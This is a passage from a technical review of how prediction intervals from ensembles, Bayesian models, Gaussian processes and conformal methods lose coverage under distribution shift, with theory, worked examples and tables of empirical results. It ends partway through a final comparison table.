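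The network underestimates the variance where training points are sparse because it can move its mean toward each point, leaving little error from which to estimate the variance. A single observation can be used to estimate a variance only if the mean is already known. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists overfitting of the variance among the problems of such networks.

The predicted variance can fail to grow outside the training data because the network extrapolates it. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Far enough out in any direction, every output of such a network follows a straight line, including the output for the variance, and no training example there corrects its slope. If the output is log σ and falls by 0.1 per unit of x, then ten units beyond the data the predicted standard deviation is 37% of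 its value at the edge. Detlefsen and colleagues avoid this collapse by making the variance approach a preset value far from the data, but someone has to choose that value.

A deep ensemble adds the variance between its members' means to the noise variance they predict. This calculation does not compare the new input with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that replace engineering simulations. Members that extrapolate alike will therefore agree even when the input is far from the training data. Suppose the members' means are on average 2 too low and have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that every member correctly predicts a noise standard deviation of 1. The ensemble's predicted standard deviation is then √1.25 ≈ 1.12, and its 95% intervals contain 58% of outcomes. For the intervals to contain 95%, the standard deviation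 between the members' means would have to be about three times as large.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this kind of agreement in networks that pass information between connected points, such as traffic sensors. Ensemble members with different starting weights converged to very similar predictions. Under covariate shift their errors grew, but the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was less than 3% better than a single network's.

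Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal a bias they all share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this in *Position*, a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, using a function that oscillates quickly on the left of its range, where there is almost no noise. Their ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members made similar predictions there, so the epistemic estimate was low and the error was counted as noise. This happens because the variance that minimises the negative log-likelihood for a mean with bias b is σ² + b², where σ² is the true noise variance. Within the training range, the inflated noise estimate can keep coverage of y close to nominal, even though the two kinds of uncertainty are mislabelled. In a region without training outcomes, there are no errors from which the model can learn to inflate the noise estimate.

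### How the prior and the starting weights fill the gap

The spread can be arbitrary for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a linear model predicts temperature, and one of its inputs is 1 if snow covers the ground and 0 otherwise. All training data come from summer, so this input is always 0 during training. In winter, snow lowers the temperature by 5 °C. The model is right about everything else, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C.

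The coefficient for snow never affected a training prediction, so its exact Bayesian posterior is the same as its prior. If the prior has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the 95% intervals on snowy days contain 0.2% of outcomes. They contain 61% if the prior standard deviation is 2.5 °C, and nearly 100% if it is 5 °C. All three priors give identical predictions for every summer day, so no test on summer data could favour one of them.

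In an ensemble of such models, the random starting weights play the role of a prior. Training never changes the coefficient for snow, so each member keeps its starting value, and the members differ by exactly the scale of those values. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that, for models that fit their training data exactly, the variance between members is α² times the squared length of the part of x that points in directions absent from the training data, where α is the scale of the starting weights. Doubling α therefore doubles the stated epistemic standard deviation, whatever the true effect of snow is. If training includes a penalty that pulls unused weights to zero, every member's snow coefficient becomes zero. Monte Carlo dropout then adds no variance either, because switching off a zero weight doesn't change the prediction.

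Disagreement between ensemble members is no more reliable a sign of ignorance when the networks are large. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses ensembles whose members have more weights than they need to fit the data. The variance between these members measures how much the prediction would change if the model had more capacity, which matches Bayesian uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features.

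Real data sets often contain inputs like the snow variable, such as the corner pixels in the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which are always black. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that the posterior for the weights on such pixels equals the prior. If noise later makes the corners bright, these random weights disturb the prediction. The paper's experiments measured classification accuracy rather than coverage. On clean photographs, a network that averaged over a close approximation of the posterior was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way with a penalty on large weights. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network classified only 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the other. Many approximations of the posterior that need less computation do not have this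 problem, so the choice of approximation also affects predictions for inputs unlike the training data.

Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, at a rate set by the kernel. In one common kernel, the correlation between function values at distance d is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length-scale. At distance 1 from a single exact observation, the standard deviation of the function value is 99% of its prior level if ℓ is 0.5, 47% if ℓ is 2 and 20% if ℓ is 5. Training data can help estimate ℓ, but only for the region they cover. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) observes that the kernel with the best results on validation data need not be the one that behaves well under extrapolation.

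### When the posterior settles on the wrong function

Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, summarise theory showing that if a model cannot represent the true distribution, its predictive distribution can stay miscalibrated however large the sample becomes. The posterior typically concentrates on the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. Its spread generally misstates the uncertainty even about that value, so credible sets can have arbitrarily low coverage.

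Suppose that the true function is f(x) = x², that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.1. A Bayesian model that allows only straight lines converges to y = x − 1/6. It estimates the noise standard deviation as 0.125 because it counts the line's misfit as noise. Its 95% intervals for y contain 95% of outcomes on average over the training range, but only 78% at the ends. Beyond that range, coverage falls to 37% at x = 1.1 and 5% at x = 1.2.

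The credible interval for f(x) is even more misleading. With 10,000 training points, the standard deviation of f(x) at x = 1.2 is 0.003, but the line is wrong by 0.41. A neural network could represent x², but Jiménez and colleagues argue that regularisation and finite data bias the fit of flexible networks too, and many functions that fit the data equally well differ outside the training range.

In *Position*, a paper on Bayesian methods, Melev and Kauermann (2025) reject the idea that a posterior quantifies uncertainty by itself. Bayes' rule gives the distribution over models that minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. This objective does not require intervals to contain the truth at any particular rate in repeated samples. Melev and Kauermann therefore treat the posterior as a weighted ensemble of models and want its intervals checked on further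 data.

Their first simulation used linear regression with 20 coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, a known noise variance of 4, and only 30 training observations. They tried 21 priors, one for each whole number from −10 to 10. Each prior centred all the coefficients on that number, with a variance of 2. For each prior they measured the coverage of 90% prediction intervals on 300 test cases and averaged over ten repetitions. Coverage never reached 90%, and it fell to about 50% for the priors centred furthest from zero. The intervals were equally wide for all priors, because in this model the posterior variance does not depend on the observed outcomes, even when they conflict strongly with the prior.

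The authors then used 30 further observations to choose more extreme quantiles of the predictive distribution. This restored 90% coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5, but widened the intervals. For priors centred outside that range, the samples from the predictive distribution did not reach far enough into its tails to include the observed outcomes.

In a second simulation, the fitted model omitted one of the variables used to generate the data. When that variable's coefficient was 1, the results resembled those of the first simulation. When it was 3, neither the original nor the adjusted intervals reached 90% coverage, though the adjusted ones came closer.

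In the first simulation, coverage was unexpectedly below 90% for the prior centred on zero. This prior was correctly placed and wider than the distribution that generated the coefficients, so exact calculation should give at least 90% coverage on average. The shortfall may come from the small number of repetitions or from numerical error. Theory predicts the decline for distant priors, but these priors were far worse than a careful analyst would choose, and the models were not neural networks. The study also had no distribution shift, because the 30 observations used for adjustment came from the same distribution as the test cases.

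Newer methods that avoid a prior have a similar weakness. Predictive Bayesian inference, the approach behind the TabPFN bands of Fortini and colleagues, obtains a posterior from a model's predictions of future observations. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) proves that the resulting credible sets can have coverage arbitrarily close to zero if the predictive model misses relevant features of the data.

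### The same inputs with different outcomes

The distribution of y given x can shift without any change in the inputs. Suppose forecasters upgrade their weather simulation, and real temperatures are then D degrees higher than before for the same simulated values. The training data and new inputs are the same with or without the upgrade, so any rule that uses only these gives the same interval in both cases.

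Each outcome y in world A corresponds to the outcome y + D in world B. If the rule has 95% coverage in both worlds, its interval misses y at most 5% of the time and y + D at most 5% of the time, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. An interval that contains both is at least D wide. If D can be large, no rule with usefully narrow intervals has nominal coverage in both worlds. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help, since they have the same distribution in both worlds.

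In two worlds, A and B, outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their means differ by D. A 95% interval needs a width of 7.8 °C if we know which world the outcomes come from. An interval that covers at least 95% of outcomes in both worlds needs a width of 10.6 °C when D = 4 °C and 26.6 °C when D = 20 °C. When D = 4 °C, the 7.8 °C interval for world A covers 48% of outcomes in world B.

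A few outcomes can distinguish world A from world B, even though no number of inputs can. Suppose we raise an alarm if the original interval misses at least three of the next ten independent outcomes. With D = 4, the chance of an alarm is 1% in world A and 96% in world B.

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift also depends on which variables the model receives. Lawal and colleagues train on data collected by a low-cost air-quality sensor before December and test on later data. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the test points lie outside the training range. But winter conditions and sensor ageing change how the sensor's readings relate to the true carbon monoxide concentration. The model receives temperature and humidity but not the date or the sensor's age, so readings similar to those in the training data correspond to different concentrations in the test data. If the model also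 received the sensor's age, part of this change would become a covariate shift.

The two-world argument also applies to covariate shift if the new inputs never occurred in training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an example in which every training input is 0 and the outcomes are coin flips, while at a new input, 1, the outcome always equals a hidden bit. The training data are equally likely under both values of the bit, and an interval shorter than 1 cannot contain both 0 and 1, so its coverage at input 1 is zero for at least one value. Unlike in the weather example, unlabelled inputs at least show that the inputs have changed. A single outcome at input 1 would reveal the bit, but if each training input had only a 0.1% chance of being 1, a sample of 500 would include no such input with probability 61%.

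### What conformal prediction requires

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage even when the model is wrong, but it requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. Suppose there are 99 calibration errors and one new error, with no ties. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is 95/100. If new errors tend to be larger than the calibration errors, high ranks become more likely and the guarantee no longer holds.

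Exchangeability can fail even if training and use involve the same kind of case. Lawal and colleagues give the example of repeated measurements on jet engines. If the calibration set contains measurements from engines that also appear in the training set, the network predicts those measurements more accurately than it will predict measurements from a new engine, so the calibration errors are too small.

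How much coverage can a shift remove? Let P be the old joint distribution of (x, y) and Q the new one. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For an interval rule that stays fixed, "the interval contains the outcome" is one such event. The two probabilities of this event therefore differ by at most TV(P, Q), so

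coverage under Q ≥ coverage under P − TV(P, Q).

A conformal interval also depends on the calibration data, but Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that the bound still holds. Let h(x, y) be the probability, over calibration sets, that the interval for a new case with input x contains its outcome y. Coverage is the average of h over new cases. Since h lies between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance, TV(P, Q).

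The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose 10% of cases are replaced by cases drawn from those the intervals used to miss. The total variation distance is 0.095, and coverage falls by the same amount, from 95% to 85.5%. Usually the loss of coverage is much smaller than the bound. In the re-weighting example, the distance is 0.4 and coverage falls by 0.12.

For intervals of constant width, coverage depends only on the absolute errors, so the distance between their distributions gives a sharper bound on the loss of coverage. If errors change from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), the total variation distance is 0.38 for the errors and 0.21 for their absolute values, while coverage falls by 0.12. A shift in an input that has no effect on the errors does not reduce coverage, even if the distance between P and Q is 1.

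*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two CDFs. For an interval of fixed half-width q, coverage is the CDF of the absolute error at q, so a shift can change coverage by at most the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the old and new distributions of absolute error. This distance can be much smaller than total variation. If one instrument rounds errors to even hundredths of a degree and another to odd hundredths, they never record the same value, so the total variation distance is 1. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the CDFs of the absolute errors differ by less than one percentage point.

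Neither distance is known in advance. Correia and Louizos note that estimating total variation from samples is impractical, and they use distances between CDFs instead. The change in coverage, averaged over all nominal levels, is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of old and new errors multiplied by the maximum density of the old errors. For absolute errors in regression, estimating this distance still requires outcomes from the new distribution.

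### A bound for gradual drift

In many applications the distribution changes a little every day, so the calibration cases do not share a single distribution P. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that requires no assumption about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on each other. Let R be the list of the n calibration errors followed by the new error, and let Rᵢ be the same list after calibration case i and the new case have traded places. For ordinary split conformal prediction with nominal coverage 1 − α,

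coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) Σ TV(R, Rᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n calibration cases. If the data are exchangeable, trading places does not change the distribution of the list, so every term is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

For independent cases, TV(R, Rᵢ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution from k days ago is at a distance of 0.001k from today's, and there is one calibration case for each of the last 100 days. Coverage can then fall by at most 10 percentage points, so 95% intervals have at least 85% coverage. With 500 days, the guarantee drops to 45%, because most of the calibration cases are older. One of the remedies that follow from the theorem is to give recent cases more weight.

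For a single abrupt shift, the general bound is weaker than the simpler one. If all calibration cases come from P and the new case comes from Q, the general bound allows coverage to fall by nearly twice TV(P, Q) when the distance is small. However, it also covers drift and dependence.

### When coverage rises

Barber and colleagues also show that, if there are no ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1) plus the same average of distances. Mild departures from exchangeability can therefore cause only mild undercoverage or overcoverage, but predicting which requires further assumptions.

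Coverage rises if the noise shrinks. With a predicted standard deviation of s = 1 and a true one of σ = 0.5, the 95% interval contains 99.99% of outcomes, and an interval half as wide would still contain 95%. Coverage also rises if familiar inputs become more common, up to 98% in the re-weighting example. It can rise far from the training data too, if a Gaussian process returns to a very wide prior there.

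Gains and losses in coverage can cancel. Suppose that after a shift the noise halves at half of the inputs and a bias of 0.65 appears at the other half. Coverage becomes 99.99% in the first group and 90% in the second, so the average is still 95%.

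## What experiments found about coverage under shift

Theory gives an upper limit on how much coverage a shift can remove, but the actual loss depends on the data and the method, so researchers have to measure it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) increased the shift in steps and checked the uncertainty estimates at each one, which set the pattern for later studies. They studied only classification, where a network assigns a probability to each possible label. They rotated and translated the MNIST digits, and they applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities, to photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. In data on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values.

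Ovadia and colleagues found that every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and that methods that were well calibrated on unshifted data usually did not stay so under shift. Temperature scaling, for example, adjusts a trained network's probabilities with a single constant fitted on validation data. It worked well on unshifted images, but on shifted advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than the unadjusted network. Deep ensembles did best in most experiments, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational Bayesian networks did best on digit images but so badly on the advertising data that they were left out of that comparison.

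### Prediction sets for shifted images

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured the coverage of these published predictions for images. In classification, the counterpart of a 95% interval is a prediction set, the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Its width is the number of labels in it. The table shows coverage, with the average number of labels in parentheses. The figures for shifted images are averages over all angles of rotation, or over all kinds and intensities of corruption.

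| Method | Digits, no shift | Digits, rotated | CIFAR-10, no shift | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 99.7% (1.0) | 47.2% (1.7) | 96.4% (1.3) | 82.3% (1.8) |
| Temperature scaling | 99.9% (1.1) | 52.4% (2.3) | 98.5% (1.6) | 89.9% (2.6) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.9% (1.1) | 55.2% (2.3) | 98.7% (1.6) | 88.6% (2.3) |
| Deep ensemble | 99.8% (1.0) | 51.6% (2.1) | 99.2% (1.5) | 91.1% (2.4) |
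| Variational network | 100.0% (1.5) | 71.5% (4.9) | 97.6% (1.6) | 88.1% (2.2) |

Without shift, the classifiers' coverage is well above 95% because a prediction set must contain at least one label, and on easy images the most probable label alone is nearly always right. Well-calibrated regression intervals don't have this margin. Comparing the ensemble's 91.1% coverage on corrupted photographs with 95% therefore understates how much coverage it lost.

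On the rotated digits, the variational network had an advantage in coverage, but its prediction sets contained almost five of the ten labels on average. Sets that large may be appropriate for some of these images, since the rotations go up to 180 degrees and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. On ImageNet, the ensemble's coverage fell only from 97.0% to 92.3% under corruption, but its average set grew from 13 labels to 105.

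Such growth can at least serve as a warning. When the digits moved sideways, the size of the variational network's sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the shift. The other methods' sets also grew, but too little to maintain coverage.

### Regression intervals without the noise

Kompa and colleagues also measured 95% prediction intervals on nine regression data sets, this time without shift. The next table gives averages over all nine and the results for one of them, on the electrical output of a power plant. Widths are in standard deviations of the outcome.

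| Method | Average coverage | Average width | Power plant coverage | Power plant width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94% | 2.23 | 96% | 1.05 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 1.86 | 96% | 0.98 |
| Variational network | 96% | 1.55 | 96% | 1.00 |
| Variational, last layer only | 96% | 1.29 | 96% | 0.98 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 0.81 | 43% | 0.34 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 63% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.25 |

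Much of the ensemble's result probably comes from how the study built the intervals, so it is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks. Each interval ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the predictions of 40 ordinary networks. If each network returned a single number, as the description suggests, these are intervals for f(x) and leave out the noise in y.

The interval widths support this reading. On the power plant data, the ensemble's intervals were a quarter as wide as the variational network's. If errors are normal, shrinking an interval with 96% coverage to a quarter of its width reduces its coverage to about 40%, which was the ensemble's coverage. Lawal and colleagues, whose ensembles include a noise term, measured at least 92% coverage without shift on each of seven data sets, including the power plant data.

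The study did not test conformal methods. In the version published in 2021, Kompa and colleagues explain that these methods require exchangeable data, which they did not want to assume, and that they had set out to test approximate Bayesian methods and their popular alternatives as people use them. The study also did not test regression under shift, so it can't show how intervals for a numerical outcome behave when the data change.

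### Temperature forecasts for other seasons and climates

*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) introduced a regression data set with a natural shift. It contains ten million rows of weather data from around the world, and the task is to predict air temperature from 123 meteorological variables. The training data run from September 2018 to early April 2019 and come from tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test data run from mid-May to early July 2019 and come from snowy and polar climates.

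The baseline was an ensemble of ten gradient-boosted tree models, each a sum of many small decision trees, rather than a neural network. Each model predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The ensemble's root mean squared error was 1.52 °C on unshifted test data and 2.37 °C on shifted data. Malinin and colleagues did not report coverage. If the errors were normal and 95% intervals did not widen as the error grew, coverage would fall to about 79%. Any increase in the predicted variance would make this drop smaller.

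Their main measure replaces the predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain predictions, and tracks the error that remains. A model scores well if it is most uncertain where its errors are largest, but the score depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Halving every stated standard deviation would not change the score, even though intervals that had contained 95% of outcomes would then contain only 67%.

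The disagreement between the ensemble's means detected shift better than the total variance, which also includes the noise. A randomly chosen shifted row had a higher disagreement than a randomly chosen unshifted row 78% of the time, and a higher total variance 66% of the time. However, the total variance was slightly better for picking out the accurate predictions.

### Image regression with new ranges, hospitals and countries

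Gustafsson and colleagues directly measured the coverage of neural network intervals under shift. They assembled eight data sets in which a network predicts one number from a small image, then added variants of the two synthetic ones to make twelve. The training sets had between 6,592 and 20,614 images. The ten methods they tested all used the same network design and had a target coverage of 90%.

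In the synthetic data, the network counts cells in a simulated microscope image or estimates the angle of a chair. The "wider range" variants train on 51 to 150 cells and test on 1 to 200, or train on angles between 15 and 75 degrees and test on 0 to 90. The "gap" variants leave the middle of the range out of the training data.

The real data sets differ between training and testing as follows:

- **Wealth:** satellite images from different African countries.
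- **Heart volume:** ultrasound images of contracted hearts in training and of filled hearts in testing.
- **Brain tumour size:** scans from a random split, so there is hardly any shift.
- **Skin lesion size:** photographs from Austria in training and from Australia in testing.
- **Area of cell nuclei:** tissue slides from different institutions, with different staining.
- **Building area:** aerial images of Austin and Chicago in training and of rural Austria in testing.

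Before testing, both ends of every interval were moved by a constant, chosen so that coverage on validation images was exactly 90%. This also corrected the intervals of the plain ensemble, which otherwise reflected only differences between the predictions of five networks. The table shows coverage on the test images. The last two columns are for a version of the Gaussian network that can withhold a prediction.

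| Data | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression | Gaussian with refusal | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Cells, wider range | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 52% | 89% | 54% |
| Cells, gap | 64% | 68% | 66% | 71% | 64% | 89% | 49% |
| Chairs | 91% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 97% |
| Chairs, wider range | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 66% | 90% | 66% |
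| Chairs, gap | 66% | 75% | 69% | 73% | 70% | 91% | 65% |
| Wealth | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart volume | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| Brain tumours | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% | 88% | 97% |
| Skin lesions | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% | 60% | 91% |
| Buildings | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% | 77% | 65% |

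Without shift, all five ordinary methods had close to 90% coverage. On the real data sets, none of them reached 90%. Results were similar at nominal levels of 80% and 95%.

Coverage outside the training range can be estimated for the synthetic variants. In the "wider range" version of the cell data, about half of the test images lie inside the training range. If coverage for these images is still 90%, they contribute 45 percentage points to the total, so the observed 50% to 59% implies coverage of 10% to 27% for the rest. The same calculation gives 4% to 18% for the chairs. For images inside a gap in the training range, it gives 38% to 52% for cells and 18% to 45% for chairs. By these estimates, the networks did better between familiar values than beyond them, although their intervals still missed the true value in most cases.

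The five methods each average between 76% and 80% coverage across the six real data sets, but their coverage on a single data set can differ by almost 30 percentage points. The Gaussian ensemble is best for heart volume, skin lesions and buildings but worst for cell nuclei, where the constant-width conformal intervals do best. The authors could not explain this reversal. The predicted variances may have shrunk on slides with unfamiliar staining. On the validation slides, the Gaussian networks' intervals were wider on average than the conformal ones, but the study gives no widths for the test slides.

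### When a network refuses to answer

The refusal mechanism uses an internal layer of the network, which turns each image into 512 numbers. A mixture of four normal distributions describes how these numbers vary among the training images. The network gives an interval for a new image only if the image's density under this mixture is higher than the densities of the 5% of validation images with the lowest densities.

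Filtering out images worked almost perfectly on the synthetic data but did little on the real data. For the "wider range" version of the synthetic cell data, the filter kept 54% of the images, close to the share inside the training range, and coverage rose from 54% to 89%. For the real heart-volume data, it rejected 29% of the images. The original intervals missed 27% of the outcomes, so rejecting the right images could have removed every miss. Coverage rose only from 73% to 75%, because about two thirds of the intervals for the rejected images would have contained the outcome.

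A related score, based on the distance to the nearest training images, made coverage worse on the building data. When it was used to refuse 16% of the images, coverage on the rest fell from 70% to 65%. Intervals for the refused images would therefore have contained the truth more than 90% of the time, which suggests that images can be easy to measure even when they look unusual.

Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of p(x). That might help, but no model of the inputs can detect a change in p(y | x) that leaves p(x) unchanged. They used only one network design and 64 by 64 pixel images, and they did not tune the training for each data set.

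### Engineering data at three grades of shift

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues compared twelve methods on seven engineering data sets, with 95% intervals and five repetitions. Four of the methods are neural networks. The others are Gaussian processes, tree models and conformal methods built on these. The study tested each method at three grades of shift:

1. **No shift:** a random split of the data.
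2. **Soft shift:** the training data favour low values of one variable, such as outdoor temperature, and the test data favour high values, but both span the whole range. A row one standard deviation below the mean enters the training data with probability 82%, and a row one standard deviation above it with probability 18%.
3. **Hard shift:** the test data come from a regime that is absent from training. For example, the model learns the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and then predicts the strength of older concrete.

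On five of the seven data sets, the hard shift requires extrapolation. On the other two, the training and test inputs overlap, but their relation to the outcome changes. In one, jet engines develop a new type of fault, and in the other, an air-quality sensor enters its first winter. The table averages coverage over all seven data sets. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage among several groups of test cases, such as bands of age or humidity. Width is a share of the outcome's full range.

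| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile regression network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
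| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Split conformal, trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of those answered | 0.36 |

Without shift, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every data set. Under soft shift, average coverage fell modestly, but most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst group than on average. On three of the data sets, the groups are bands of the shifted variable, so coverage would fall most where the new cases differ most from the old ones.

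Under hard shift, the eleven methods that always give a prediction had coverage between 40% and 75%. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage across these methods was 46% on the five extrapolation tasks and 81% on the other two. On the air-quality sensor data, coverage dropped abruptly at the start of winter. In one run, all the methods shown had at least 93% coverage on held-out data from before December, so validation on the autumn months would not have revealed the problem. The deep ensemble's coverage was then between 77% and 84% in each month from December to March.

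No method was consistently better on the interval score either. A rank test found no systematic difference (p = 0.63), though with seven data sets it could have detected only a large one.

### Three ways the intervals failed

A tree model predicts a constant beyond the last value at which it splits the data. One task was to predict a building's heating load from its design, with windows of up to 25% of the floor area in training and 40% in testing. At 40%, two tree-based models predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. The intervals from tree-based methods that always give a prediction covered between 2% and 4% of outcomes. Conformal calibration could not correct this because the margin it adds was learned from data where the predictions were accurate.

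Gaussian processes gained coverage by widening their intervals, and how much they widened depended on the kernel. In a task about wear in a ship's gas turbine, one kernel gave 100% coverage at high speeds, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcome's range. Choosing the kernel by validation on the training regime led to a different family of kernels, which reduced coverage to 80%, and to 54% for the conformal version. In the heating task, choosing the kernel this way raised coverage from 8% to 48%, and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version.

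Deep ensembles widened their intervals where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error across the data sets. But the widening was too small, and coverage was only 60%. Multiplying all widths by a constant might recover much of the lost coverage without changing their order. Choosing that constant would require outcomes from the new regime, unless a constant fitted on the old data also worked there, which Lawal and colleagues did not test.

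Tuning on old data gave no consistent benefit under hard shift. Across 280 combinations of method, data set and repetition, the rank correlation between the improvement in interval score on validation data and the improvement on test data was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, tuned models beat the default settings 49% of the time.

### An audit of weighted conformal prediction

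Weighted conformal prediction, one method in the study, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs and returns an infinite interval when those cases carry too little weight. Under hard shift, it returned infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% in the extrapolation tasks. An infinite interval is sensible when the calibration data have no bearing on the input, but it gives no usable prediction to people who still have to make a decision.

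Its finite intervals were not always reliable. In the concrete task, it gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, about eight per run, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value. It gave them for 63% of the jet engine cases, with 97% coverage, and for 32% of the air-quality sensor cases, with 95% coverage. No theorem guaranteed the high coverage in these last two tasks, because re-weighting the inputs cannot correct a change in p(y | x).

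The method was designed for soft shift, yet it still refused 54% of cases in the heating task and 76% in a task with only 308 ship-resistance measurements. To find out why, Lawal and colleagues computed the effective size of the calibration set, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. For example, if 10 of 100 cases have weight 9 and the rest have weight 1, the effective size is 180²/900, or 36. The effective size was 12 in the heating task and 7 in the ship task. Where it was above 120, the method refused at most 1% of cases.

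The weights were estimates from a classifier, so bad estimates could have been another cause. A second test used the exact weights, which were known for six data sets because their soft shift had been constructed. The method then refused 28% of cases instead of 26%. Better estimates of the weights would not have helped, but more calibration data in the right region probably would have.

Putting measurements from the same jet engine in both the training and the calibration data lowered split conformal coverage on new engines, even without shift. Coverage fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. The intervals were about a quarter narrower, so they would have looked better to anyone who did not check their coverage on new engines.

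The study's training sets had at most 3,000 rows, and each data set had one shift variable and one threshold. Larger networks or other thresholds could change individual results. The failure under extrapolation is less likely to depend on these choices, because the training data do not determine how the target behaves outside their range.

### Steel data from a new source

A hospital or factory often wants to know what happens when data arrive from a place that contributed nothing to training. Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026), in *SteelAgent*, analysed benchmark results for predicting the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment. The benchmark used conformalised gradient-boosted trees with a nominal level of 90%. Each test left something different out of training and calibration, and the one for whole families also used fewer records (1,357 instead of 1,636):

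| Left out | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

The intervals for new sources were 9% wider than those for random records. In the benchmark's separate test of point predictions, the typical error of a similar tree model more than doubled, from 114 to 277 MPa. If errors of that size were normal with mean zero, intervals 412 MPa wide would cover about 54% of measurements. The lower observed coverage would make sense if the model's predictions were too high for most of a source's steels or too low for most of them, but Volkov and colleagues did not have the individual predictions needed to check this.

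Average coverage over held-out sources is also a poor predictor of coverage on the next source. In a simulation with twelve groups of data, a simple linear model was calibrated on some of the groups and tested on two left out at random. Coverage on those two averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. Coverage on a new group could therefore be close to the nominal level or close to zero.

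### Where the studies agree and why their rankings differ

Intervals that include the noise, or that a calibration step has corrected, usually have close to nominal coverage without shift, although tree models in particular can fall short. No method in these studies kept nominal coverage on every shifted data set while also answering every case. The results for ensembles show how much the loss depends on the shift:

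| Study | Shift | Nominal | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompa and colleagues | Corrupted photographs | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Kompa and colleagues | Rotated digits | 95% | 100% | 52% |
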